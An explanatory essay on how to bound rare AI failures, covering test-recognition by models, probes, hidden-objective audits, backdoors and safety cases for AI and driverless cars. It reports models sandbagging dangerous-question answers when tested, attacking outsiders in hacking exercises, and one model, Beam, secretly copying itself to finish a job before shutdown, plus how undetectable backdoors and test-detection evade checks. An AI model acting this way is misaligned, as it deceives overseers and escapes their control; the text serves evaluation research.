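Harmless-looking changes of wording matter just as much. Rewording one request about spreading xenophobia raised the estimated probability that another model, Phi-4, would give a harmful reply from about one in a million to 19%. An estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to others, even close paraphrases. Angell and colleagues addressed this by estimating the risk for thousands of reworded requests. They could reliably predict the worst risk among 70% of these from the other 30%, but both groups contained the same kinds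 of rewording. The method needs access to the model's weights, and so far they have tried it only on single replies from models that don't reason before answering.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies importance sampling to the questions instead of the replies. Its program learns which questions a model tends to get wrong and samples those more often. This method estimated error rates of 0.1% to 0.01% with a relative standard error of about 1%. Random sampling would need about 100 million questions to estimate an error rate of 0.01% as precisely.

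*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for estimating the probability of a rare bad behaviour when a tester can only send prompts to the model. The method starts with 1,000 artificial prompts, keeps the tenth that come closest to causing the behaviour, creates variations on those, and repeats. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the behaviour was a runaway reply of more than 6,000 tokens (pieces of words). After three rounds, 23% of the prompts caused one, so the estimated probability was $0.1^3 \times 0.23$, or about one in 4,300. This took 3,700 queries, in which random sampling would have found about one case. But the artificial prompts are strings of tokens that few people would type, and generating them with a different model changed some estimates by a factor of up to 100. Eshra and colleagues say that their figures are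 not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

| Method | Rarest event within reach | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment simulation (Williams and colleagues) | 1 in 200,000 replies in ordinary use | Recent real conversations |
| Extrapolation (Jones and colleagues) | The worst prompt among up to 1,000 times as many as in the test | A test set with every important kind of prompt |
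| Unsafe copy (Angell and colleagues) | About 1 in 10,000 replies to a given prompt | The model's weights |
| Adaptive questioning (*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*) | About 1 in 10,000 questions | A fixed distribution of questions |
| Repeated selection (Eshra and colleagues) | About 1 in 4,300 artificial prompts | Permission to send a few thousand prompts |

Only deployment simulation directly estimates how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use, and it can't help with a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest combining it with importance sampling, which could detect rarer failures with the same amount of computing if the testers know which conversations are likely to go wrong. The combined method still couldn't find a failure that depends on an ability the old model lacked, if nobody had a reason to ask the old model for anything that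 required that ability.

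## What if the model can tell that it is being tested?

Any forecast based on a test relies on the system behaving the same way in use. Volkswagen deliberately broke this assumption in about 590,000 diesel vehicles it sold in the United States. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the company's engineers realised that they could not design an engine that would both meet the limits on nitrogen oxides and attract enough buyers, so they wrote software that recognised the official test. In that test, a car stands on rollers and follows a published schedule of speeds. When the software detected this schedule, it ran the emission controls well enough to pass. On the road it cut them back, and the car emitted up to 40 times the legal limit.

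Repeating the laboratory test on Volkswagen's cars a thousand times would have measured their exhaust there very precisely, but would not have shown what they emitted on the road. The cheating came to light after West Virginia University published a comparison of road and laboratory measurements in March 2014. That year, Volkswagen's engineers improved the software's ability to recognise tests by having it check the angle of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is tested on rollers. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that it would screen cars for such software, according to its *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. A settlement also requires Volkswagen to test its cars in use, with portable equipment like that used to expose the cheating.

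A language model can learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" both for this ability and for a model's reasoning that it is being tested.

### More trials of the wrong thing

Suppose an agent misbehaves with probability $p_0$ when it treats a task as real and $p_1$ when it suspects a test, and that it suspects a share $q$ of the tester's tasks. The test then measures

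$$q\,p_1+(1-q)\,p_0 .$$

If the agent never misbehaves when it suspects a test, only the unsuspected runs carry information about $p_0$. By the $3/n$ rule, $n$ runs without a failure give the bound

$$p_0 \le \frac{3}{n(1-q)} .$$

A million clean runs bound $p_0$ at 3 per million if the agent doesn't suspect that any task is a test, at 30 per million if it suspects 90% of the tasks, and at 3,000 per million if it suspects 99.9%. If it suspects all of them, no number of clean runs gives a bound. These figures are optimistic because they treat the unsuspected tasks as a representative sample. A task that leaves a password exposed looks more like a test than one that asks for a spreadsheet, so most of the unsuspected runs may offer no temptation to misbehave.

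Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, name the gap itself. If $P_T$ is the rate of some behaviour in tests and $P_D$ the rate in use, the differential is $P_T-P_D$. In their example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and the developer considers anything up to 10% acceptable. If tests suppress scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25%, and the model fails a standard that it seemed to meet. (The 20 points are invented for the example.)

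They also prove that an average score cannot show whether a model behaves differently in settings that look like tests and settings that look like real use. One model might misbehave every time in the first kind of setting and never in the second, while another misbehaves half the time in both. Over an equal mix of the two, both models average 50%. Most safety tests are even less able to detect the difference, because they include no settings from real use.

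A failure in a test proves that the model can fail in that way, even if it can tell that it is being tested. If there is good evidence that the test makes misbehaviour more likely than real use does, the rate in the test is an upper bound on the rate in use. The model's ability to detect tests most weakens claims that the rate in use is below some limit, especially for deception, which a model has the most reason to hide from a tester.

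### How often do models suspect a test?

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Each model worked as a research assistant in a simulated AI company and had opportunities to sabotage safety research. Another model played the users and generated the tool results. An automated grader flagged a few runs as sabotage. Researchers read some of these, and all the ones they read were false alarms.

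The models often raised the possibility of a test, though. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% of cases, or 36.3% when it reasoned in writing first. The figures for the early Opus 4.5 were 12.7% and 17.1%. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the institute could not read its reasoning. A model that mentions a test may not believe it is in one, and the models often went on to treat the situation as real.

To find out how models recognized the tests, the researchers took records of their own colleagues using Claude Code and reran the same tasks in the simulated environment. Even the best model could hardly tell the real sessions from the simulated ones. It was right 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The simulated tools therefore looked real enough, but the models could still pick out the sabotage scenarios because these tasks were more sensitive than everyday work.

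A model may suspect a test because of the kind of task it is given, and better simulators cannot fix that. If it would be just as suspicious of a real task of that kind, the test is still representative, since the suspicion would affect both equally. Nobody can check this until someone gives the model such work for real. Replaying real conversations avoids most of the suspicion, as OpenAI found with ChatGPT, but ordinary conversations rarely give the model a chance to sabotage anything.

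Souly and colleagues also note that a model might sabotage research only when it is very confident it won't be caught, and their tests would miss that. Their results are evidence against sabotage at every opportunity, a weaker finding than "no sabotage found" might suggest.

Apollo Research drew a stronger conclusion from a similar result in early 2026. It found no serious misalignment in preliminary tests of Claude Opus 4.6, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo gave no formal assessment. In a statement quoted in gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*, Apollo said it did not believe it could gain much evidence either way without substantial further experiments. This seems right, because a model that behaves well while remarking that it is being tested has mainly shown that it knows how to behave in a test.

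A model that doesn't mention being tested is no easier to judge, because it may still recognize the test. Anthropic's account of Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, says that the model mentioned tests less often than its predecessor, but further analysis suggested that it could often distinguish tests from real use without saying so. As a check on the company's tests, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often its Beam model mentions being tested during safety tests with how often it does so in replies to real users' prompts. The rates were similar except in tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). A large difference would have been a warning, but Reflection AI accepts that a lack of such mentions does not prove that the model is unaware.

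### Does suspicion change behaviour?

Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to imagine leading a country and to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Each prompt gave forecasts of the chance of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost, each either low or high. Every model rated all 32 combinations ten times, then rated them all another ten times with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values." added at the start of the prompt.

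With that sentence, the average rating fell from 20.7 to 7.3, with drops of between 5 and 27 points for every model. Without the sentence, the chance of success had the most influence on the ratings for 17 models, and civilian victims had the most influence for three. With it, civilian victims had the most influence for 12. This happened mainly because the models gave less weight to success and popularity, and the evidence that they gave more weight to civilian victims is weak. A tester who saw only the ratings given with the sentence would misjudge both how warlike the models are and what drives their judgments.

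But the added sentence reveals both that there is a test and what is being graded, so a model may treat it as an instruction. A model that recognises a test on its own may still have to guess what is being graded. *HarvestBench* (2026) separates the effects of these two pieces of information in a game in which avoiding animals puts the player at a disadvantage. One message told the models playing it only that this was an evaluation. A second added that their treatment of animals would count towards the score. The first message cut the share of animals that Claude Sonnet 5 killed from 19% to 10%, and had no clear effect on Claude Haiku 4.5. The second cut the share below 1% for both models.

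Other experiments found only small effects. In *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran seven open-weight models (models that anyone can download) through about 39,000 episodes in which they could falsify records, use a tool they had been warned against, or deliberately answer dangerous questions wrongly. Telling the models that they were being evaluated tended to reduce all three behaviours, but only weakly. Circumstances mattered more; for example, when the instructions implied a preferred version of events that contradicted the facts, the average rate of false records rose from 1.2% to 24.8%. Four of the seven models also took part in the war study, so the different results probably come more from the tasks and the wording than from the models.

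A lower figure did not always mean a safer model, either. Qi and colleagues measured the share of dangerous questions that a model answered correctly. If that share falls once the model learns it is being tested, while the model does as well as ever on harmless questions, it is hiding an ability that the tester wants to measure.

If telling a model that it is being tested barely changes its behaviour, that behaviour may not depend on whether it is in a test, or the model may have assumed a test all along. *Value Leakage* (2026) treats an effect of the announcement as evidence that models had not already assumed a test. Telling a model that it is in real use doesn't rule out that assumption, because the model may still treat the situation as a test. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models told that they were in real use still reported being in a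 test 15% to 55% of the time. Similar behaviour under the two labels therefore doesn't establish that a model behaves similarly in tests and in real use.

### Is it simulated, or is somebody judging me?

A model that can tell it is being tested may conclude that the people and computers around it are simulated. It may then do things that it would avoid if somebody could get hurt, so the test will overstate its misconduct. The model may instead conclude that somebody is judging its conduct and hold back, in which case the test will understate its misconduct.

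Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, measured the two beliefs separately. They gave eight models 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to people outside the exercise. They also searched the models' written reasoning for signs of either belief.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Stated that its tool results were fabricated |
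|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

GPT-6 Astra might attack less often if it believed its targets were real, so its 32% attack rate is hard to interpret. Mythos 5 seldom thought its tool results were fabricated, and in only 2% of runs did it consider that its alignment might be being tested. The newer Claude models considered this far more often and hardly attacked at all. They may be better aligned than Mythos 5 or better at recognising such a test, but Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much each contributed.

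Discarding every failure in which the model thought nothing was real would be a mistake, because models sometimes think this in real use too. The investigation began because Mythos 5 had attacked real people while describing them as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend counting such misconduct as important evidence of a failure. Good behaviour from a model that thinks it is being judged deserves less weight as evidence.

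### Reading the suspicion from inside

If a model's words don't reveal whether it has recognised a test, its internal activations might. A probe is a simple formula that reads one property from them. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built probes for six open-weight models from 16 pairs of prompts. The prompts in a pair were alike except that one suggested a real user and the other an evaluator. If $a(x)$ is the list of activations at one layer after the model has read prompt $x$, the probe's direction is the average difference

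$$v=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\bigl(a(x_i^{\text{use}})-a(x_i^{\text{test}})\bigr).$$

To score a new prompt, the researchers measure how far the model's activations on it point along $v$. A high score means that the model represents the prompt as real use, or at least that the activations resemble those for the prompts about real users.

They then tried the probes on benchmark questions and real chats. At the best layer of each model, the probe scored a random chat higher than a random benchmark question more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the models carry some information about the difference, but a probe just above 70% would misjudge many individual prompts. Two of the models already contained some of this information before their developers trained them to be assistants.

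The models seldom put any of this into words, and the probe's score hardly predicted when they did. At least 93.9% of each model's replies contained no sign of awareness. Anthropic has reported a similar gap with a method that translates activations into sentences. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, the method detected signs of test recognition on 26% of the problems in a well-known programming benchmark and in 16% of a test for destructive actions, compared with under 1% of real conversations. Such a reading is evidence of what the model represents, but it takes a behavioural experiment to show whether the model acts on it.

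### Turning the suspicion down

Researchers can also steer the model, which means adding a multiple of $v$ to the activations at one layer while the model is writing. A positive multiple should make the situation seem more like real use to the model, and a negative one more like a test. A tester could thus use a positive multiple to suppress the model's recognition that it is being tested, and see whether it still behaves well.

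*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a successful trial of this idea. Researchers had trained a model to add type hints (labels for the kind of data a piece of code handles) only during evaluations. Steering it towards real use made it add fewer of them. OpenAI and Apollo Research ran a related experiment on a model they had trained not to scheme. It took more covert actions when they suppressed its reasoning about being tested, and fewer when they inserted such reasoning. At least part of the improvement in its test scores therefore depended on its awareness of the test.

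Steering is imprecise, however. In Heidari and colleagues' experiments, steering towards "test" made most of the models mention tests more often, but steering towards "real use" did not reliably make them mention tests less, largely because they already hardly did so. Strong steering made one model return empty replies. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), steering towards awareness of being tested turned one refusal into compliance with a harmful request, while in another case the model complied after being steered away from awareness. Both results are possible if the steering direction combines the idea that nobody is real with the idea that somebody is judging the model.

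If misconduct increases after steering, the cause may be damage to the model rather than a change in what it believes. Testers can check for this by adding a random direction of the same size. If misconduct increases just as much, the increase had little to do with the model's suspicion that it was being tested. If nothing changes after steering, the model may behave well whether or not it suspects a test, or it may still recognise the test in a way that $v$ does not capture. A good result is therefore stronger evidence than an ordinary clean test, but it does not show how the model would behave in real use.

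### Searching for an objective somebody has hidden

Probes test for a property that the researcher has already named. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tried a more open search, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to get high scores from the reward model, the program that scores its replies during training, by exploiting that program's supposed faults. They also trained it not to admit this. Four teams who did not know the objective then had three days to find it.

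Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the training data, analyzed the activations, and used prompts designed to draw the objective out. The fourth team could only send the model messages, and it failed. Access to the internals and the data evidently helps, although four teams and one model are too few to establish how much.

The exercise shows that auditors can find a hidden objective, but it is weaker evidence of how often they would miss one. The teams knew there was one to find, and the researchers had planted it using documents that a search could turn up. If an objective emerged by accident in ordinary training, there might be no such documents to find.

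The value of a clean audit depends on the miss rate. Suppose that before the audit there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden objective, and that auditors never raise false alarms. If they find nine in ten such objectives, a clean audit lowers the chance to

$$\frac{0.1\times0.1}{0.1\times0.1+0.9}\approx 1.1\%.$$

If auditors find only half of hidden objectives, an audit that finds nothing lowers the probability that a model has one from 10% to 5.3%. Developers can estimate the miss rate by planting objectives in many models and giving them to auditors who don't know which models have one. Even if the auditors found all of 30 planted objectives, the $3/n$ rule would allow a miss rate of up to 10%, and that limit would apply only to objectives like those somebody thought of planting.

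Newer audits are often automated and look mainly at behaviour. Reflection AI had another model audit Beam 320 times, in 16 scenarios that each gave Beam a job and an unrelated chance to weaken a control on itself. The company discarded audits in which the auditor judged that Beam had recognised the test. In the rest, Beam never resisted shutdown or undermined oversight. But it broke the rules in about 30% of the audits on unauthorised persistence, all in one scenario where it learned that it would be shut down before it could finish its job. Beam copied itself to an outside workspace so that the copy could finish the job, and never disclosed this. It had usually acknowledged in its reasoning that copying itself was forbidden before doing so.

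At most 120 of the audits concerned oversight. If they were all independent, the absence of failures would put the failure rate in those six scenarios below 2.5%. But each scenario was run 20 times, so they probably provide much less evidence than 120 independent audits would. Discarding the audits in which Beam seemed to recognise the test removes some contaminated results, but it leaves those in which Beam recognised the test and nobody noticed.

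Reflection AI also noticed that several other models scored perfectly in the scenario where Beam copied itself because they never realised that the shutdown would interrupt their work. More capable versions might realise this, so the perfect scores might not carry over to the next release.

### A backdoor that no test would find

Volkswagen's software could be detected because anyone who drove the car on a road triggered the bad behaviour. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir, 2022) proved that a dishonest supplier can hide bad behaviour in a model much better than that.

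The first construction uses a digital signature, which is data that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The supplier takes an honest model and adds a part that checks whether the input contains a valid signature. If it does, the model gives whatever answer the supplier has chosen; otherwise, it behaves exactly as before. Someone with the key can slightly change almost any input to hide a signature in it. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to see the difference, so no feasible number of tests would reveal it.

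An engineer who could read the model's internals might notice the part that checks signatures. The second construction prevents this for one simple training method, which starts by choosing many features at random. The supplier draws these features from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret pattern. An inspector with the complete model and all its training data still cannot feasibly distinguish it from an honestly trained one.

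Both results depend on unproved assumptions about which problems are hard for computers. The first needs only that some secure signature scheme exists. Nobody has refuted this, but nobody has proved it either, since a proof would also settle whether P equals NP. The result would still hold if one scheme were broken, as long as another remained secure. If someone found an algorithm that was faster than expected but still impractical for long keys, the supplier would only need to use longer keys. The second result needs the more specific assumption that a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard. Its difficulty is tied to that of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A fast solution to those lattice problems would remove the guarantee that the backdoor is undetectable.

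The theorem's proof for inspectors with full access covers a much simpler kind of network than today's language models. It also requires somebody to plant the backdoor and keep a key, so it does not imply that a model could accidentally acquire an undetectable habit of recognising tests. But it does rule out any efficient inspection method guaranteed to find every backdoor in every kind of model. A buyer who doesn't trust the supplier therefore needs evidence about who trained the model and how, including where the random numbers came from.

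### Which absence claims can an inspector support?

Developers do claim that their models lack certain goals. In its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic argues that its assessment found no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals and that the model was unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from the assessment. Anthropic needs the second claim because a model that had such goals and could hide them would also have passed.

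That step relies on the model's weaknesses, including its limited reliability at complex tasks. The argument can be convincing for one model but fail for its successor, which may be more reliable and better at recognising tests. The developer therefore has to make the argument again for each release, using tests of what the new model can conceal.

Internal inspection can support a claim limited to a named pattern, a set of recorded runs and a known miss rate. For example, a developer might report that a probe which detects 95% of planted cases found no sign of deliberate sabotage in 10,000 runs. By the $3/n$ rule, sabotage of the planted kind occurs in fewer than about 3.2 runs per 10,000 under those conditions. If the model recognised the runs as a test, the figure may not apply to real use.

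Such evidence falls well short of showing that the model has no hidden objective or that it will never deceive its user. By contrast, the payment service enforces the refund agent's $200 limit, so the limit holds whether or not the agent knows it is being tested.

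## What grounds for release do regulators and developers accept?

Before a car or an AI agent is released, somebody must decide whether its test results, simulations and design reviews, all of which have gaps, justify release. In several hazardous industries, engineers make that decision with a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain began requiring safety cases from offshore oil operators after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

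A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this car stops for school buses". The evidence might be that the car stopped for 60,000 simulated buses. The argument explains why results from the simulator should hold on real streets. A developer who publishes only test results leaves readers to supply the argument.

Good authors also write down doubts about their case, which specialists call defeaters. A defeater may contradict the claim (a car passed a bus last week), discredit the evidence (the simulated buses have no stop arms) or show that sound evidence does not establish the claim (the simulator is accurate but contains only straight roads). The author can answer it with more evidence, a narrower claim or a change to the car. The author records any remaining doubt and explains why the risk is acceptable.

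Recording a doubt helps only if someone acts on it. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had failed to deal with the design flaws behind the fire and had left many of its listed hazards open. People had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

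### A small safety case for school buses

Suppose a driverless taxi company wants to claim that its cars illegally pass fewer than one in 10,000 stopped school buses. The software handles most cases alone and queries a remote assistant about the rest.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| When it decides alone, the software wrongly passes fewer than one bus in 20,000 | 60,000 simulated encounters without an illegal pass |
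| Assistants wrongly clear the car to go fewer than once in 2,000 questions | 6,000 realistic test questions without such an answer |
| The car asks about at most one bus in 20 | Logs from supervised driving |

The first two figures come from the $3/n$ rule. The argument adds the two ways of passing a bus:

$$\frac{1}{20{,}000}+\frac{1}{20}\times\frac{1}{2{,}000}=\frac{0.75}{10{,}000}.$$

That is below the target, but each of the two bounds has 95% confidence, so the company can be sure of only 90% confidence that both hold. The combined confidence matters under UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products. A clause of the standard, quoted in *Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2024), calls for both a probability and a confidence for the entire chain of causes.

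The simulation result depends on the simulator reproducing whatever makes the software go wrong. A company can check this by simulating an old release that is known to pass buses. Waymo's faulty release of August 2025 drew roughly one citation per 1,800 encounters, so in 60,000 realistic encounters it should pass at least 33 buses. If it passes none, the simulator leaves out the cause, and 60,000 clean runs of the new release are very little evidence that the fault is fixed. If it passes buses at about the same rate as on the road, the company has shown that the simulator reproduces that fault, though not faults with other causes.

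The logs may also understate how often the car asks. On dark winter mornings it might ask about one bus in five, which would raise the total to 1.5 per 10,000 and make the claim false. The company could narrow the claim by making it a condition of operation in the safety case that the car asks about no more than one bus in ten, which keeps the total within the target.

### What carmakers must show, and to whom

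No one requires a taxi company to present its school-bus argument in quite this form. Rules for automated driving differ in what a developer must show before release and who judges it.

| Regime | What the developer must show | Who judges it before release |
|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | The remaining risk meets criteria that the manufacturer has set, and the car passes listed tests | An approval authority |
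| Draft UN Regulation 185 | A safety case that the car is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver | An approval authority |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The car is at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers | The government |
| US federal law | The vehicle meets the safety standards that apply to it | The manufacturer |
| UL 4600 (voluntary) | A complete safety case | An assessor independent of the designers |
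| Waymo's release criteria | The software meets twelve criteria | Waymo |

The EU regulation lets the manufacturer choose its own acceptance criteria. According to DGITM, the manufacturer must take account of accident data, the performance of carefully driven manual cars and the state of the art, where such information exists. It must also generate scenarios for reasonably foreseeable critical situations that the listed tests leave out. If the car depends on remote capabilities, the scenarios must include failures of those capabilities, so a European approval file should cover the case of a remote assistant who wrongly answers "No" about a school bus.

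The authority still needs some idea of how much risk is too much. Salem and colleagues note that nobody has concisely defined an "unreasonable" level of risk for automated cars. For driver assistance, engineers could use the human driver as a reference, because the driver could overrule the system, but a car without a driver lacks that reference. ISO 26262 does not provide one either, since it prescribes measures for each integrity level without giving the risk that remains after a developer applies them.

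The UN rules use an imagined driver instead. A UN forum adopted them in June 2026 in two versions. One is a regulation that binds the countries applying it, including EU members and Japan, which recognise one another's approvals. The other, which Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes as non-binding, is a template for countries such as the United States and China. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) said the rules would take effect in about a month, but the binding version takes longer. The United Nations (2026) circulated it as a draft on 30 July 2026, and countries have six months to object. It takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

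Neither version sets a numerical target. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) states that the draft template does not set "objective and quantitative performance requirements". According to meeting records on GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's co-chair of the drafting group explained that the texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after release than on strict pass/fail tests. Authorities may audit the evidence and ask for more tests.

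Consumer Reports (2026) objects that a comparison with a hypothetical human is insufficient without objective criteria for measuring it. Braking simulations by de Gelder and Op den Camp support this objection. Their two models of a careful driver gave such different results that the same car could pass or fail depending on which model the manufacturer chose.

Britain still has to solve the same problem. Its Automated Vehicles Act requires ministers to publish safety principles that hold automated cars to the standard of careful and competent drivers, and the government plans to have the full regime in place in the second half of 2027.

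UL 4600, which Philip Koopman helped to write, sets no pass mark either. It lists many topics that the developer must address or justify leaving out. This makes developers less likely to overlook a known hazard, but an assessor can find a safety case complete and still disagree that the risk is acceptable.

Waymo published its twelve release criteria in 2025. They include the predicted risk of collisions, performance in staged conflicts, obedience to traffic rules and cybersecurity. Waymo presumably applied these criteria to the version that drove past school buses. It did not publish the thresholds, so outsiders cannot tell which results would lead it to refuse a release.

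### The Cybercab and American self-certification

In the United States, a carmaker certifies that its vehicle meets the federal standards, and NHTSA can investigate afterwards. On 3 September 2026 Tesla began commercial rides in Austin with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla had certified that the car met all applicable standards. The same day, NHTSA opened an examination, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles, to find out how far the certification depended on Tesla deciding that some standards did not apply.

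Amazon's driverless taxi company Zoox had instead petitioned NHTSA and received approval in July, according to Stan (2026) in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*. Lambert (2026) reported in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* that Tesla had to answer NHTSA's questions under oath, with $139 million at stake. Tesla answered all 21 questions, but the public version of its reply contains no information, according to Rivers (2026) in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*.

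NHTSA is rewriting its equipment standards for brake pedals, windscreen wipers, lighting and mirrors because they assume a human driver. As of May 2026, no federal safety rule for automated driving was in force, so Tesla could prove that the Cybercab complies with every standard without showing that its software stops for a school bus.

American law makes it hard to add a safety case to these standards because a federal standard must be specific and objective, as Sidley notes, and a safety case is neither. NHTSA must judge "unreasonable risk", but Consumer Reports observes that the agency does so mainly in defect and noncompliance cases, when the vehicles are already on the road.

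### What AI developers argue

A system card for an AI model usually contains far more test results than argument. For example, OpenAI's simulation of internal coding tasks supports the claim that GPT-6 Astra misbehaves less often than its predecessor on the company's own work, but it can't establish that about six serious flags per 10,000 tasks is few enough for release.

Comparisons with a predecessor also allow standards to slip. If a developer accepts models that misbehave up to 10% more often than the last, the rate of misbehaviour could nearly double in seven releases. Carmakers can compare self-driving cars with human drivers, a standard that does not change with each release.

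*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments that advanced AI is safe to deploy into four kinds. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, that it would not try, or that trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe. The argument from inability is the easiest to test, but it stops working as models improve. In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give meaningful help to people trying to make biological or chemical weapons, so it released the model with stricter safeguards, and its case for release then depended on them.

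In *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (2025), Korbak, Clymer and colleagues worked out the argument from control for a hypothetical agent used inside an AI company. They argue that the agent would not succeed in leaking sensitive data even if it tried. A red team trains a copy of the agent to leak data, and the developer measures how often the copy gets past the monitoring. The argument holds only if the copy is at least as good at leaking data as the real agent and the monitoring works as well in use as it did in the test. It does not depend on the agent being honest, which is its main advantage when the model may recognise tests. However, the argument fails if the real agent is better at hiding than the copy.

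Anthropic has also argued that its models would not attempt sabotage. In October 2025 it published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, which it rated very low but not completely negligible. METR, an outside evaluator, reviewed the report and broadly agreed with the conclusion, but criticised parts of the argument. Most AI safety claims get less scrutiny than this. However, the report came out five months after the model's release, so it could not have been a ground for releasing the model.

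No authority has to approve any of these arguments in advance. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models by the time they put it on the market. They must explain why they consider the model's risks acceptable, using criteria they set themselves. Carmakers do much the same under Regulation 2022/1426, but they must then wait for approval.

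In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave a US government institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. Government testers can find dangers that a company missed, and they can draw on classified knowledge of weapons. The agreements did not set a level of risk at which a company must hold a model back, or define how much evidence would be enough to release one.

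### What Article 14 requires when nobody reviews single decisions

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. Oversight measures must suit the system's risk, autonomy and context of use.

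The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone it until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. It does not apply directly to cars, which have their own approval law. The shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision. It makes an explicit exception for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other systems, a provider can argue that monitoring and a working stop control are enough.

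How much protection this gives depends on how common the error is. A recruitment agent might reject 2,000 applicants a day, with an overseer checking 100 of the rejections. If a fault makes 5% of the rejections wrong, the overseer should see about five wrong ones on the first day and can stop the agent after it has wrongly rejected roughly 100 people. If one rejection in 10,000 is wrong, the overseer will see a wrong one about every 100 days, by which time the agent will have wrongly rejected about 20 people. Both estimates assume the overseer recognises every wrong rejection they check. For rarer errors, the provider therefore has to rely more on what it established before release.

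Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) warn in the second Singapore Consensus on AI safety research that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, so the people in charge may struggle to understand and verify the oversight. A person who can stop a system but learns of problems only from an AI monitor cannot respond to those the monitor misses. A provider that relies on such an arrangement under Article 14 should therefore have to show how often the monitor misses problems.

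### Is approval before release worth the delay?

Consumer Reports wants American regulators to have safety cases independently assessed, because the cases could otherwise become "unreviewed self-attestations". In its December 2024 survey, 68% of American adults wanted stricter safety standards for automated vehicles than for ordinary ones. This suggests public support for stricter regulation, but it is not evidence that approval would catch dangerous cars.

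The argument against delaying release is that delay also injures people. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves of RAND estimated that releasing automated cars when they are slightly safer than human drivers, instead of waiting until they are nearly perfect, could save hundreds of thousands of lives over several decades. The estimate assumes that the cars are safer than human drivers at release, which is what an approval authority would be checking.

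Waymo's record gives a rough idea of the harm from delaying a safe fleet or releasing a dangerous one. Over 271 million miles, its cars had about 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. At four million miles a week, delaying such a fleet by six months would lead to about 21 more of these crashes, if its rides replace human driving mile for mile. A fleet twice as dangerous as human drivers would cause about 22 extra in six months, and the danger would be evident from its record by then.

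Let $b$ be the share of applicants with such a dangerous fleet, and $d$ the share of those that the review catches. A six-month review prevents more crashes than it costs if

$$22\,b\,d > 21\,(1-b).$$

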